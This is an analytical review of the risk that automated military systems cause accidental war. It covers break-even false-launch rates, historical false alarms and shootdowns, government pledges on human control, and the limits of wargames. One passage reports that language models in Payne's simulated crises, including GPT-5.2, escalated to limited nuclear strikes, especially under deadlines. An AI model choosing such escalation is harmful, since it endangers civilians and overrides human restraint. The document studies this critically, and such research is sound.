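Schwartz and Horowitz found fewer drawbacks for the threatening country than they expected. Compared with human control, automation did not significantly increase the public's sense of threat, support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament. They suggest that an explicit nuclear threat had already pushed these attitudes close to their limits. The researchers did not ask Russians whether they would approve of such a system, so the perceived risk of an accident is the only clear drawback the study measured.

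In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO countries against automating nuclear launches. Because the threat in their scenario protects a conquest, the results show how an aggressor might benefit from automation, but they are only indirect evidence that automation would deter an attack on a country that adopts it.

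### How rarely the machine would have to misfire

Automation lowers the yearly risk of nuclear war only if it prevents more deliberate attacks than it causes false launches. Let a be the yearly chance of a deliberate attack, c the share of attacks that automation would prevent, and q the yearly chance of a false launch that automation adds. If every false launch leads to war, automation reduces the risk only if

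q < a × c

If the yearly risk of attack is 1% and automation cuts it by a fifth, the gain is 0.2 percentage points. The machine must then add less than one false launch every 500 years. The table gives the break-even rate for other values:

| Yearly risk of deliberate attack | Automation prevents 5% of attacks | Prevents 20% | Prevents 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 false launch in 20,000 years | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
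| 1% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 200 |
| 2% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 100 |

The safer a country already is, the less automation can add to its safety and the more reliable the machine has to be. The assumed cut of a fifth may also be too large. In the first experiment, support for defying Putin was between 42% and 47%, so automation reduced it by about a tenth. If would-be attackers responded similarly, which is a large assumption, the machine could misfire no more than once in 1,000 years.

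A rival might also automate. If the 1% is the annual chance of an attack by either side, and two automated systems together prevent a fifth of attacks, each must misfire less than once in 1,000 years, on average, for the pair to prevent more attacks than they cause. A false launch by one could also trigger the other before anyone had time to explain the error.

Switching the system on only in a crisis, as the Soviet Union apparently planned to do, helps if leaders have enough time to check warnings. If a crisis carries a 10% chance of deliberate attack and automation cuts that by a fifth, automation lowers the total risk only if it adds less than 2 points to the chance of a false launch in each crisis. In the earlier illustrative crisis, a rule of firing on every unresolved alarm would add about 9 points if leaders had three minutes to decide, but only half a point if they had six. Both figures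 assume that human leaders would launch half the time. Automation would therefore lower the total risk if leaders had six minutes, but only if staff cleared alarms in one minute on average.

### Why testing cannot show such a rate

If a system runs for n years without a false launch, we can rule out yearly false-launch rates above about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that a system launches falsely less than once in 500 years, its owner would have to run it for about 1,500 years without a false launch. Even if Perimeter had been on continuously since 1985, almost 42 years without a false launch would rule out only yearly risks above about 7%, which is 35 times the break-even rate.

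Engineers could instead run 1,500 copies for a year, or feed one copy centuries of simulated alarms. But copies of the same program would share its faults, and simulated alarms can only include situations that somebody thought of. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that opponents could also manipulate a system's inputs. Even if the system passed a test a million times, it might still fail on an input designed to deceive it. Each significant software update would also require new tests.

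Engineers might also estimate each part's failure rate and multiply the rates together, but as with Marsh's estimate for two kinds of sensor, the true combined rate could be far higher if one cause made several parts fail together.

The benefit is just as hard to prove. Researchers would need tens of thousands of years of records to detect a fall in the yearly risk of attack from 1% to 0.8%. A government that automated its launch decision would therefore be relying on judgement about both the benefit and the danger.

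### Safeguards and what they cost

A system like Perimeter, which waits for nuclear explosions, would not respond to the false missile warnings that cause most of the risk in the probability models. It could still respond to an accident with one of the country's own warheads or a terrorist bomb in the capital, because either might set off the sensors and cut the link to the leaders at the same time, and the sensors could not identify who was responsible. Such events are probably much rarer than false warnings, so this design has the best chance of meeting the break-even rate.

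This design is also less useful, because it mainly deters an enemy who hopes to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders. A country whose missile submarines would survive an attack and could still receive orders has little need of it. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend strengthening the ability to retaliate as the surest protection for nuclear-armed states. The design would also be useless for a threat like the one over Estonia, in which the machine had to respond to ordinary aircraft.

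Requiring a person's approval weakens the commitment to retaliate, since an officer may refuse, but retaliation does not have to be certain to deter an attack. If an officer would approve launches in response to half of real attacks and a tenth of false alarms, an attacker would still face a 50% chance of destruction, while launches on false alarms would fall by 90% compared with full automation.

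An officer may not be able to tell a real attack from a false alarm. War on the Rocks explains that Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed the satellite warning in 1983, had noticed that it showed suspiciously few missiles and that radars had not seen them. If a sealed bunker's links have failed, the officer inside may have only the machine's data. Training may not help enough. The Bulletin describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In simulations they did trust it, and afterwards they wrongly told the researchers that there had been other evidence.

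An override creates a similar conflict. It lets a leader stop a malfunction, but it also lets the leader back down, which makes the threat less credible.

Finally, a threat deters only people who know about it, and Soviet officials described Perimeter publicly only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a government is unlikely to prove that its system exists by sharing the code, because an enemy might find a weakness. It could instead hold a demonstration or stake its reputation on a public announcement. It could also bluff, since a believed bluff brings the same advantage without the risk of a false launch. If rivals expect bluffs, they may ignore a real system, which would then create that risk without deterring them.

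### What governments have promised

No nuclear-armed government has publicly adopted fully automatic launch. On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have long had a policy of keeping people in control of all actions critical to such decisions. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India told a United Nations committee in October 2026 that humans should make the decision. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Russia has made no such pledge.

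The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes a section of the 2025 US defence act under which AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The section's official title, given in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, calls it a "sense of Congress", which normally expresses a view without creating an enforceable ban.

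Governments have been less willing to accept international rules. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. According to the United Nations, the vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. All the nuclear-weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*.

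The resolution covers more than the American-Chinese statement, which concerns only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep that promise while letting AI interpret the warnings, choose the targets and recommend a launch. It could probably even use a system like Perimeter without breaking the promise, as long as the officer in the bunker was free to refuse.

On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no time frame (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). On 4 December the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control, but all nine of those countries had boycotted the conference (The Straits Times, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control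 of all weapons*).

Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding agreement against automated launch, which each country would also write into its own law. They concede that compliance might be impossible to check, since governments would have to reveal the same secret software they would need to reveal to make an automated threat believable. They expect a formal promise to help mainly because a government would suffer more for breaking it.

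## Real misidentifications that did not lead to war

Armed forces have often mistaken harmless objects for attackers, and none of the mistakes described here started a war. They are a rough check on the simulations because each incident shows where the five-link chain broke. Nobody fired in response to the nuclear false alarms, and the victims' governments did not respond to the shootdowns with force.

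### A simulated attack on live screens

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and two other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Engineers had been testing a computer with a simulated attack, and the test data had somehow entered the live warning system, which automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Engineers could not reproduce the failure, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

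Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the response in a memo to President Carter, which a White House aide passed on with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. They received data directly from some of the sensors as well as from NORAD, and the radars showed none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on NORAD's display. The officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

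At least ten fighters still took off, as Forden recounts in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow answered that this was not satisfactory. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the American take-offs or only read about them in the newspapers, so little can be inferred from the incident about how Moscow would have reacted to a larger alert.

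### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages formatted like real warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 28 May 1980 a faulty chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. The first false warning lasted six seconds, and officers dismissed it at once, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screens showed 2 submarine missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200.

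Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alerts in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) and found that every command post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's staff could not help much at first because they had no display of what their computer was sending.

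The duty officer at Strategic Air Command had orders to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack. About two minutes after the first false reading on 3 June, he sent the crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The response was effectively automated, since he had to give the order regardless of his own opinion of the warning. The consequences were small because the order was easy to reverse. Strategic Air Command later told duty officers that, under most conditions, they should first compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data.

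The alarm continued long after it was disbelieved. According to the timeline in Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), NORAD reported three minutes after the first reading that no sensor had detected anything, but did not give its formal "no" until 26 minutes later, when a real intercontinental missile would have been about to land. A Pentagon officer called a threat assessment conference, apparently to close the matter. The conference led to further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

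The error returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, programmers had installed a change to catch a repeat, but it did not catch this one immediately. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to the bombers again, and stood them down 13 minutes after the Pentagon's conference had ended. Podvig concludes that having a person in the loop guarantees little, because people follow checklists, and these checklists did not include the possibility that the machine was wrong.

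The White House may also have been slow to learn of the doubts at the command posts. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that William Odom, a military aide, telephoned the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report that the Soviet Union had launched 250 missiles, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back and was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other sensors showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, and Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, since that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the November alarm began later in the morning.

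Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war, because trained people had judged the data correctly. People at the command posts did, but if Gates's account is accurate, the official closest to the president believed the warning for several minutes. In 1985, the congressional watchdog GAO testified that NORAD's false events had not stopped, even after the repairs.

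### Sunlight on clouds

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from a satellite sensor. Soviet warning satellites watched the edge of the Earth so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. That night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that sunlight reflected off high clouds into the satellite's view, and the computer reported five missile launches.

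The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false because it showed so few missiles, the radars had not confirmed them, and the system was new. He could not check the satellite warning himself, so he relied on what he expected a real attack to look like. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched if the same effect had produced hundreds of false missiles.

The popular account that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is doubtful. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, write that the alarm also went automatically to the general staff. Several levels of command above Petrov would have assessed it, and some specialists believe that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before firing. His report still mattered because it reached commanders who expected the worst. Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet forces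 had mistaken a South Korean airliner that strayed into their airspace for an American spy plane and shot it down, killing 269 people.

In 1995, a false alarm over a Norwegian research rocket reached President Boris Yeltsin. Russian radar operators thought the rocket resembled an American submarine-launched missile, perhaps one meant to blind their radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. Yeltsin activated the briefcase that connects Russian leaders to their commanders. Forden infers that working satellites must have shown him that no larger attack was under way.

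### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. A crew member detected a type of identification signal that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and reported an F-14. The signal may have come from another aircraft, because his equipment stayed fixed on the spot where he had first pointed it instead of following the airliner. Another crew member then reported that the aircraft was descending, although it was climbing.

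The captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the contact. He gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The ship's Aegis combat system supplied accurate tracking data, which the crew misread. The system could not identify types of aircraft, so the common claim by writers on automation that the crew overrode its correct identification is wrong.

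Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in the same document that the errors had probably made no difference. He reasoned that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe had reason to defend the crew, but if he was right, a better classifier would have saved the airliner only by positively identifying it as civilian in time.

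Crowe had also wrongly told the public that the airliner was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its usual air corridor. The inquiry found that it was climbing at 400 to 475 miles an hour inside the corridor, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Iran accused the United States of shooting the aircraft down on purpose. Iran was then about to begin a ceasefire in its long war with Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. Under the court's 1996 *Settlement Agreement*, the United States paid $61.8 million to the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, or about $249,000 per victim.

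### Allied jets and an airliner over Tehran

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. A British military inquiry found that the Patriot system had classed the Tornado as an anti-radar missile and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. In both cases people made the final decision to fire, but they trusted an incorrect signal from the machine. According to Horowitz and colleagues, US Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". These shootdowns are strong evidence about misidentification and the use of force, but not about counter-escalation between enemies, because the victims were on the same side.

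Ukraine International Flight 752 took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Iran's air-defence forces were expecting the United States to retaliate. Iran's official investigation said the crew of a mobile air-defence unit had not realigned its radar after moving it, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. The operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, failed to reach his commanders and fired without permission. An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide. All 176 people aboard died.

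Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting it. Most of the dead were Iranian or Canadian, and the aircraft was Ukrainian. The foreign governments affected were not part of the military confrontation, and they went to court. If the same operator had shot down an American passenger aircraft, his mistake would have tested the fourth link that night, when both sides were already on high alert.

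### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Two recent misidentifications led to friendly fire. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg mistook two American fighters for cruise missiles, fired at both and shot one down, according to a Navy investigation published a year later. In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, whose six crew members survived.

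On 25 December 2024, Russian fire mistakenly hit an Azerbaijani airliner, which crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. President Putin apologised within days but acknowledged only in October 2025 that Russian missiles had exploded near the aircraft. Relations between Russia and Azerbaijan suffered badly, but Azerbaijan did not respond militarily.

The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children, differs from these cases because the United States was already at war with Iran, so even a proven machine error could not have started that war. The role of AI is also not established. Press reports citing American officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

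### Did governments hold back because they could explain?

Sceptics of accidental war can cite all these cases. Governments usually want to avoid war, and a single mistake leaves them time to apologise, pay compensation or wait.

The record supports the first half of this argument better than the second. Iran held back in 1988 even though it publicly insisted that the attack was deliberate. The first American explanation of that attack was wrong, and Iran took three days to admit shooting down Flight 752. Forden adds that Russia would not trust American assurances during a missile alarm, because a real attacker would give the same assurances.

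Restraint must therefore have come mostly from the wronged government's own interests. Iran in 1988 was exhausted by eight years of war and much weaker than the United States. This fits the Stanford game, in which players' choices depended on whether China wanted to escalate. But it also means that past peaceful endings are a poor guide to a crisis in which the wronged government expects to fight soon anyway.

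### What zero wars can rule out

Suppose that every incident has the same chance p of leading to war and that the incidents are independent. The chance that n incidents all pass without a war is then (1 − p)ⁿ. We can reject any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Setting it equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the limit of about 3/n already applied to automated launch systems. Statisticians call it the rule of three. It overstates the limit when n is small, so the table also gives the exact value:

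| Incidents without a war | n | 3/n | Exact limit per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners shot down by an opponent's forces: Korean Air (1983), Iran Air (1988) | 2 | Over 100% | 78% |
| Nuclear false alarms that reached senior officers: six American (1977–1983), one Soviet, one Russian | 8 | 38% | 31% |
| Detections that NORAD staff assessed as possible threats, January 1979 to June 1980 | 147 | 2% | 2% |

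The first row is only a sample, and a historian could find more shootdowns between opponents. Thirty shootdowns without a war would lower the limit to about 10%.

The third row is less reassuring when converted to a yearly risk. Hart and Goldwater counted those 147 detections in 18 months, or 98 a year, so a 2% chance for each would mean about two mistaken launches a year. Adding minor alarms lowers the limit per alarm, but the limit per year depends only on the length of the record. The 47 years since November 1979 rule out a yearly risk above about 6%.

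The assumption that all incidents are alike matters even more. Suppose that 95 of 100 incidents happen in calm periods and cannot lead to war, while 5 happen in crises and each has a 30% chance of doing so. There would still be a 17% chance that none of the 100 led to war. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, Wright (2015) worries about such a false alarm during a crisis.

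In another example, summarised by the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan points out that a false alarm might have come during a Soviet missile test. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the alarm of 3 June, a Soviet submarine exercise launched four missiles, one of which seemed to threaten North America and led to a threat assessment conference. Had the two events coincided, the sensors would have detected real missiles. Staff might still have noticed that the numbers did not match, but they would have lost their best reason to doubt the alarm.

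### Records that only survivors can write

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a risk only from the cases that survived it. A large nuclear war would probably leave nobody to compile a list of false alarms, so any such list will contain only alarms that ended peacefully.

Philosophers disagree about whether a long peace is evidence of safety. Some argue that it is not, because survivors would observe a long peace however dangerous the weapons were. Others treat it as ordinary evidence. If each of the eight alarms in the table had carried a 30% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been only about 6%, so our survival counts against a risk that high.

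This bias does not affect the shootdowns, because historians would survive a conventional war to record it. But it is hard to decide which incidents to count. The Gulf of Tonkin incident was a misidentification that helped bring about a much larger war, yet it appears on no list of accidental wars because American leaders chose to respond as they did. If it is counted, the record contains one war, and the rule of three no longer applies because it requires zero.

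### What the people in the loop had

The perceived risk of waiting, and not only the time available, helps explain why people stopped some false alarms but allowed the shootdowns. Petrov and the captain of the Vincennes each had about five minutes. Petrov could act on his doubts at little risk, since waiting a few minutes for the radars would not have disarmed his country. The captain believed that waiting would expose his crew to a missile. The Patriot crews and the operator in Tehran had the same fear and even less time.

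A person in the loop therefore gives the least protection with weapons that defend a ship or a base, which are also the weapons that armed forces have the strongest reason to automate. Automation would not necessarily have done worse in 1988. A program using Aegis's accurate data would have registered that the airliner was climbing, but it might still have fired on an unidentified aircraft that was approaching and did not answer the radio.

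A rule to launch nuclear weapons whenever one display showed an attack would have started a nuclear war in November 1979. A rule that also required confirmation from a separate sensor would have matched the human decisions not to launch in November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983, but only because no real launch or second fault coincided with the first fault in any of those cases.

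## What the studies assume and how the assumptions shape the results

Each study covers only part of the chain from a machine's error to war. In the table, "measured" means researchers recorded what people, programs or language models decided, "scripted" means designers fixed the event in advance, and "assumed" means an analyst chose a value.

| Study | Contact | Misidentification | Use of force | Counter-escalation | Failure to stop | Comparison without AI |
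|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma tournaments with errors | Assumed | Drawn at random | Fixed by each program | Fixed by each program | Calculated | No, every player is a program |
| Models of false missile warnings | From records | From records | Mostly assumed | Assumed | Assumed | No AI in the models |
| RAND game | Left out | Left out | Observed once | Observed once | Observed once | No |
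| CSIS games | Left out | Left out | Scripted | Measured | Scripted | No, both groups face AI |
| Stanford game in *Human vs. Machine* | Scripted | Scripted | Scripted, though players advise on the weapon's setting | Scripted | Partly measured | No |
| Aircraft identification surveys | Scripted | Machine's errors random, person's check measured | Left out | Left out | Left out | Yes, advice from a human analyst |
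| Nuclear Biscuit | Scripted | Left open | Measured | Left out | Left out | No AI in the simulation |
| Payne's nuclear crises | Left out | Left out | Measured, plus random accidents | Measured | Measured | No, every player is a model |
| Surveys on automated nuclear threats | Left out | Opinions measured | Opinions measured | Left out | Left out | Yes, a threat under human control |

Nobody has yet measured whether a machine's error makes war more likely when people decide how to respond. The wargames that include retaliation have no comparison group without AI, and the surveys with such a group end before anyone retaliates. Only the tournaments ran the same contest with and without errors, and their players were computer programs.

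One number from each study cannot simply be put into the five-link formula, because each depends on the conditions under which participants reached that link. The young civilians who accepted wrong advice about an aircraft 18% of the time did not have to shoot at it. The participants who launched in the Nuclear Biscuit had seen a report of 299 missiles, not an ambiguous signal.

### Assumptions that make war look more likely

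The accident in the Stanford game always happens, so the overall risk of accidental war is the risk of war after an accident multiplied by the chance of an accident. If a similar game ended in war 30% of the time, and such accidents happened in one crisis in 50, they would lead to war in 0.6% of crises. The weapon also fires regardless of what a team advised, so researchers cannot measure how many accidents the cautious teams would have prevented.

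In models of false warnings, short deadlines raise the risk, and they seem to matter in Payne's crises too. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. That difference is too large to be chance, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. Tabletop games have the opposite bias because a team can argue for half an hour about an exchange that lasts seconds, which is far more time than a real crew would have.

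Another assumption is that the other side cannot learn that an attack was a mistake. Let a be the chance that the side at fault admits the error and b the chance that its opponent believes the admission and holds back as a result. The chance of counter-escalation then falls from e to

e × (1 − ab)

If half of all governments admitted their accidents and opponents believed half of the admissions, the risk would fall by a quarter. None of Payne's models admitted an accident, and the tournament programs had no way to, so neither study includes this reduction. A simulation that gives players no usable way to explain an accident overstates the risk, though perhaps not by much, because opponents may reject the explanation, as Iran publicly did after the United States shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

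The options players are given can also push them towards force. In the last two rounds of the CSIS games, players had to choose a military response, and the Stanford game's second move offered few de-escalatory options. Adding peaceful options may not be enough if the rules punish restraint, as they did in Payne's crises. The most accommodating choice the models made there was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times (6.9% of their choices).

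### Assumptions that can hide the risk

Most of the calculations treat errors as independent. Whether this makes the risk look larger or smaller depends on how many errors a war requires. Suppose ten missile batteries each have a 1% chance of firing by mistake on a given day. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one fires is 9.6%, and the chance that all ten do is practically zero. If they run the same software and always fail together, both chances are 1%.

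If errors tend to occur together, a study that treats them as independent overstates the danger when a single stray shot could start a war. It understates the danger when war requires several safeguards to fail at once, as in Marsh's calculation for two kinds of sensor, or when a government would forgive one shot but not ten.

Describing a weapon's accuracy with one number leaves out how often it mistakes harmless objects for hostile ones. Suppose engineers test a classifier on 500 hostile and 500 harmless objects and it gets 95% right, which means 50 errors. Those errors could all be missed attackers, all be false alarms, or be any mix of the two. If a carrier group then met 300 harmless boats and aircraft, the same test result would be consistent with anywhere from zero to about 30 false alarms.

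Players who heard only the 95% figure might expect about 15 false alarms. They would underestimate the danger to fishing boats if the military had accepted more false alarms to miss fewer attacks.

### Where the game stops and how researchers score it

Most wargames end after two or three moves, before diplomacy has had much time to work. Suppose each turn after an accident brings a 5% chance of war and a 15% chance of a settlement. In the long run, a quarter of these crises would end in war. A game that stopped after two turns would record war in 9% of cases and a settlement in 27%, with 64% unresolved. Researchers would report a risk of 9% if they counted only the wars, or 73% if they counted every crisis without a settlement as a failure.

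Because real wars between nuclear powers are rare, many researchers score escalation instead. According to Stanford HAI, Rivera and colleagues built a framework to score how much a language model's choices could add to the risk of escalation. The Stanford game labels some defensive steps as aggressive, which probably exaggerates the danger.

A side can also have a low average score despite starting an all-out nuclear war. On Payne's ladder, limited sanctions are at rung 20 and all-out nuclear war is at rung 1,000. A side that chose limited sanctions nine times and then all-out nuclear war would average 118, slightly less than a side that announced in all ten turns that it was considering nuclear weapons.

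### How far wargames count as evidence

*Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022), the main defence of wargames as a research method, recommends them for studying rare events that are hard to observe. In its definition, as summarised by Tecott (2022) in *Article Review 157*, a wargame has human players, immerses them in a scenario, limits them with rules and makes them face the consequences of their decisions. By this definition, the tournaments and Payne's crises are computer simulations rather than wargames, and the studies of aircraft identification and automated threats are survey experiments.

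Lin-Greenberg and colleagues argue that people should behave more realistically in wargames than in surveys because games are more immersive, expert players resemble real decision-makers, and players interact with one another and face the consequences of their decisions.

The CSIS and Stanford games gave players little influence over how events unfolded. In the CSIS game, Purple escalated whatever Green did, and in the Stanford game, players' choices in the first move had no effect on the second. Players who notice that their decisions change nothing may take those decisions less seriously.

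No game can reproduce the stakes of a real crisis. Tecott thinks it is a leap to assume that players reason as policymakers would with millions of lives depending on them. It is unclear which way this biases the results, because a player who risks nothing might order a strike that a president would refuse, but fear might also lead a president to fire too early.

Samples are small, partly because members of a team influence one another. The 214 people in the Stanford game produced only 48 independent sets of decisions. Several studies also share data or scenarios. The main models of false warnings all use the same NORAD records, the game at George Mason University borrowed the Hoover Institution's scenario, and the study of West Point cadets compared them with people from an earlier survey. Agreement between studies that overlap in this way is weaker support for a finding than agreement between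 independent studies.

Most of the wargame players have been American or have worked with Americans. The Stanford players came from many countries, but *Human vs. Machine* acknowledges a bias towards the American perspective. In the later session with the roles reversed, Americans advised Xi Jinping and may have given him the caution they would want in an adversary, or the ambition they fear. Tecott also doubts whether findings from one scenario apply to others. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, similarly cautions analysts about reusing games designed to simulate combat near Taiwan to study deterrence and escalation.

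### How referees and designers affect the result

In many games, a control cell decides what each move achieves and turns the players' orders into the next situation. Goldblum and Reddie (2023) warn in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* that members of the cell could steer a game towards the result the sponsor wants. Tecott adds that referees often work under time pressure and out of the players' sight.

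Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much a referee's rulings can vary, using 378 player actions from nine games. In these games, an AI system acted as referee and dice rolls determined whether each action succeeded. Epstein kept the dice rolls the same and had the AI rule on every action again. When the AI set the difficulty of each action freely, 14% to 16% of outcomes changed. When it could only adjust a rulebook's figure, 3% to 6% changed.

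Suppose a crisis reaches war through five referee rulings, and each could change independently if the game were rerun. The chance that all five would come out the same way again is about 44% if the referee rules freely and about 79% if it starts from a rulebook. Consistent rulings can still be wrong, and human referees may be more or less consistent than Epstein's AI referees.

Aggregate results can hide these changes too. When Epstein replaced the rulebook with a panel of four AI referees, 40 outcomes changed, but the number of successful actions changed by only 8. A particular game could have gone very differently even though the totals were similar.

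Designers can make a game calmer as well as more violent. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 military representatives of NATO countries in an Arctic crisis. ChatGPT's instructions included a penalty for escalation. It used legal claims, export bans and deniable operations at sea, but never made a direct nuclear threat. Experts on Russia found it more measured than the real Russian government, and Wolfe attributes its caution partly to the penalty.

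### Pathways and probabilities

Many wargamers reply that a game is meant to show how a crisis could unfold, not how likely it is. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues say wargames are better at explaining why something happened than at predicting what will happen. Panda and Reddie likewise think a game's value lies largely in how and why players reach their decisions, which makes the discussion after the game especially important.

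A single game can be influential by showing officials a kind of failure that their plans had not allowed for. Rautenbach describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked participants and contributed to a shift in American policy away from the idea that a nuclear war could be kept under control, though one game could not show how often attempts at control would fail.

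Tecott has some doubts about the distinction between explaining and predicting. A game that shows why people act as they do should also improve estimates of how they will act, and repeating a well-designed game many times could show how much a particular factor changes the odds of an outcome.

The defence is sound for claims that something could happen, provided that players chose the steps themselves. It covers the Americans' confusion over the one-ship blockade in the RAND game, which their own reactions produced, but not Purple's nuclear threat in the CSIS games, which the designers wrote. It also does not cover causal claims, such as RAND's about the speed of autonomous systems. Goldblum and Reddie argue, for example, that researchers can assess the risks of decision-support software in nuclear command systems only by comparing games with and without the software.

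### Fiction is not simulation

Writers on accidental war often cite fictional scenarios alongside wargames and simulations. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, imagines two crises between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait in which AI-enabled weapons help bring about nuclear use. The stability–instability paradox is that nuclear weapons deter all-out war and so make smaller conflicts seem safer to start. Johnson uses the stories to argue that these smaller conflicts can get out of control.

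Fiction is useful for checking whether a sequence of events makes sense and for suggesting what to test. However, the author decides how each step turns out, and another author could write an equally plausible story in which an officer switches off the weapon. Johnson says the scenarios are meant to illustrate, not predict, but also that they offer "foresight into the probability of future AI-enabled war", which a story cannot provide. Johnson also hopes an imagined American-Chinese case will reduce scholars' dependence on a few historical rivalries, but an invented case adds no observations, so it cannot correct the resulting bias.

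The scripted parts of a wargame are fiction. The Stanford game differs from a short story because 48 teams responded to the script in their own way, and the researchers could compare their responses.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, write that wargaming's guild-like communities have often resisted advances in social science. Goldblum and Reddie set out what a game needs in order to answer a causal question: a control group, random assignment of players, identical conditions apart from the feature under study, and enough repetitions. An experiment on accidental war would randomly vary three features:

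- **Accident:** In some games, one country's weapon fires on the other's patrol boat without orders. In the others, the boat passes unharmed.
- **Response:** Some teams decide how to respond after they hear about an attack. Others write a protocol before the game, and a computer carries it out immediately.
- **Channel:** Some pairs of teams can exchange private messages and radar records. Others can only make public statements.

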